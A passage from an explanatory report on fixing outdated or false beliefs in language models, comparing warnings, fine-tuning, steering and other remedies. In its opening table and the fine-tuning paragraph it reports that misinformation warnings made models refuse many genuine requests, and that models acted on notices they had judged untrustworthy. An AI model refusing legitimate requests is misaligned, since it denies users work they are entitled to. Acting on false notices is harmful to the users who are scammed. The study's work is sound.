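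| Model | Acted on false notices, before → after warning | Acted on genuine notices, before → after warning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% → 53% | 96% → 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% → 79% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% → 52% | 99% → 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% → 7% | 89% → 48% |

The warning made Gemini much safer but also stopped it from carrying out nearly half of the genuine requests it had handled before. Gemma 2 27B had the best trade-off, while Qwen acted on almost everything with or without the warning. The models also acted on many notices they had rated untrustworthy, so a model taught to recognise a falsehood may still use it.

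Kanaan and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine ones paired with the correct actions. The models acted on fewer real scams and false claims from archives, but they also became less useful, to varying degrees. The protection was weaker when the models didn't rate credibility first, and in that condition it varied between training runs for Llama. The study concerns actions rather than factual answers, but it shows why a rejection rate alone is a poor measure of success.

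The loss of genuine requests also matters for outdated knowledge. Of the 196 false notices, 117 concerned schedules, locations or procedures, and a model should accept genuine updates of this kind. A model that has learned to treat surprising notices as likely false may reject real changes and keep using the old information.

Labelling an outdated fact as false might lead a model to deny that it used to be true. For example, a model trained to reject "B is the coach" might also deny that B was the coach in 2021. Preventing this would require dates on the label, which would make it an ordinary update.

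### Rewarding and steering towards the truth

Some fine-tuning aims to improve accuracy in general rather than correct particular falsehoods. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) describes a method that compares a model's possible answers and trains it to prefer the more factual ones. The comparison can use a reference text or signs of the model's own uncertainty, so it needs no human ratings. For Llama models, the method cut the rate of false claims by more than half in biographies and by 20–30% in answers to medical questions.

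The results aren't broken down by cause, but the version that relies on uncertainty should mainly reduce guessing. If a model names B or repeats the Edison myth every time, its low uncertainty makes the answer look reliable, and the training could reinforce the error. The version with a reference text can correct both kinds of error if the text is accurate and up to date.

Steering changes a model's hidden states while it answers, without changing its weights. Elbadry and colleagues tried this on outdated answers. They calculated the average difference between hidden states for outdated and correct answers about heads of government, then added a scaled version of that difference to the hidden states as the models answered. The direction of this difference is separate from the one their drift probe uses.

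Steering lowered the outdated name's score in all five models tested. In Llama 2 the score fell by 3.50, which cuts the name's odds against a word with an unchanged score to about a thirtieth, but the current name's score rose by only 0.03. Steering worked better in Gemma 2 9B, where the outdated name's score fell by 6.51 and the current name's rose by 4.04. Steering can suppress an old answer without supplying the new one, and the model may then guess. It had similar effects on answers that were already correct or that matched nobody on record, so using it on every question could do harm.

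Steering a model towards truth in general would need a direction in its hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. This might help when the model agrees with a claim it could identify as false. It is less promising for a falsehood the model has learned, because truth probes usually classified planted falsehoods as true. Steering towards "true" could then make the model more likely to state the falsehood.

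### Remedies against causes

In the table, "trial" means someone measured the remedy's effect, though often in small models or with planted facts. "Argument" means the entry is an inference from how the remedy works.

| Remedy | Outdated knowledge | Learned misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Trial: often helps, but old pages mislead models and some correct answers change | Trial: helps with reliable pages; searches can also return the falsehood |
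| Ranking newer pages higher | Trial: fewer outdated pages, but fewer useful ones too | Argument: may favour a new rumour over an older, accurate page |
| Editing single facts | Trial with planted facts: changes often fail to spread | Argument: may correct a detail and leave the false story |
| Continued training | Trial: few updates learned in a small, old model | Trial: restored direct answers but not decisions based on them |
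| Stating the date | Trial: helps some models that already have the new answer | Argument: no help if the claim was always false |
| Filtering training text | Argument: can't add later facts, and deleting old pages loses lasting ones | Trial: worked when researchers removed every false passage; Tilde's filter is untested for this |
| Training on labelled falsehoods | Argument: may teach a model to deny what used to be true | Trial: more claims rejected, but no check on true ones |
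| Warnings about misinformation | Argument: may lead a model to ignore real updates | Trial: fewer harmful actions, and fewer legitimate ones |
| Fine-tuning for accuracy | Argument: depends on a current reference text | Argument: depends on an accurate reference text |
| Steering | Trial: lowers the old answer more than it raises the new one | Argument: may strengthen a falsehood that the model treats as true |
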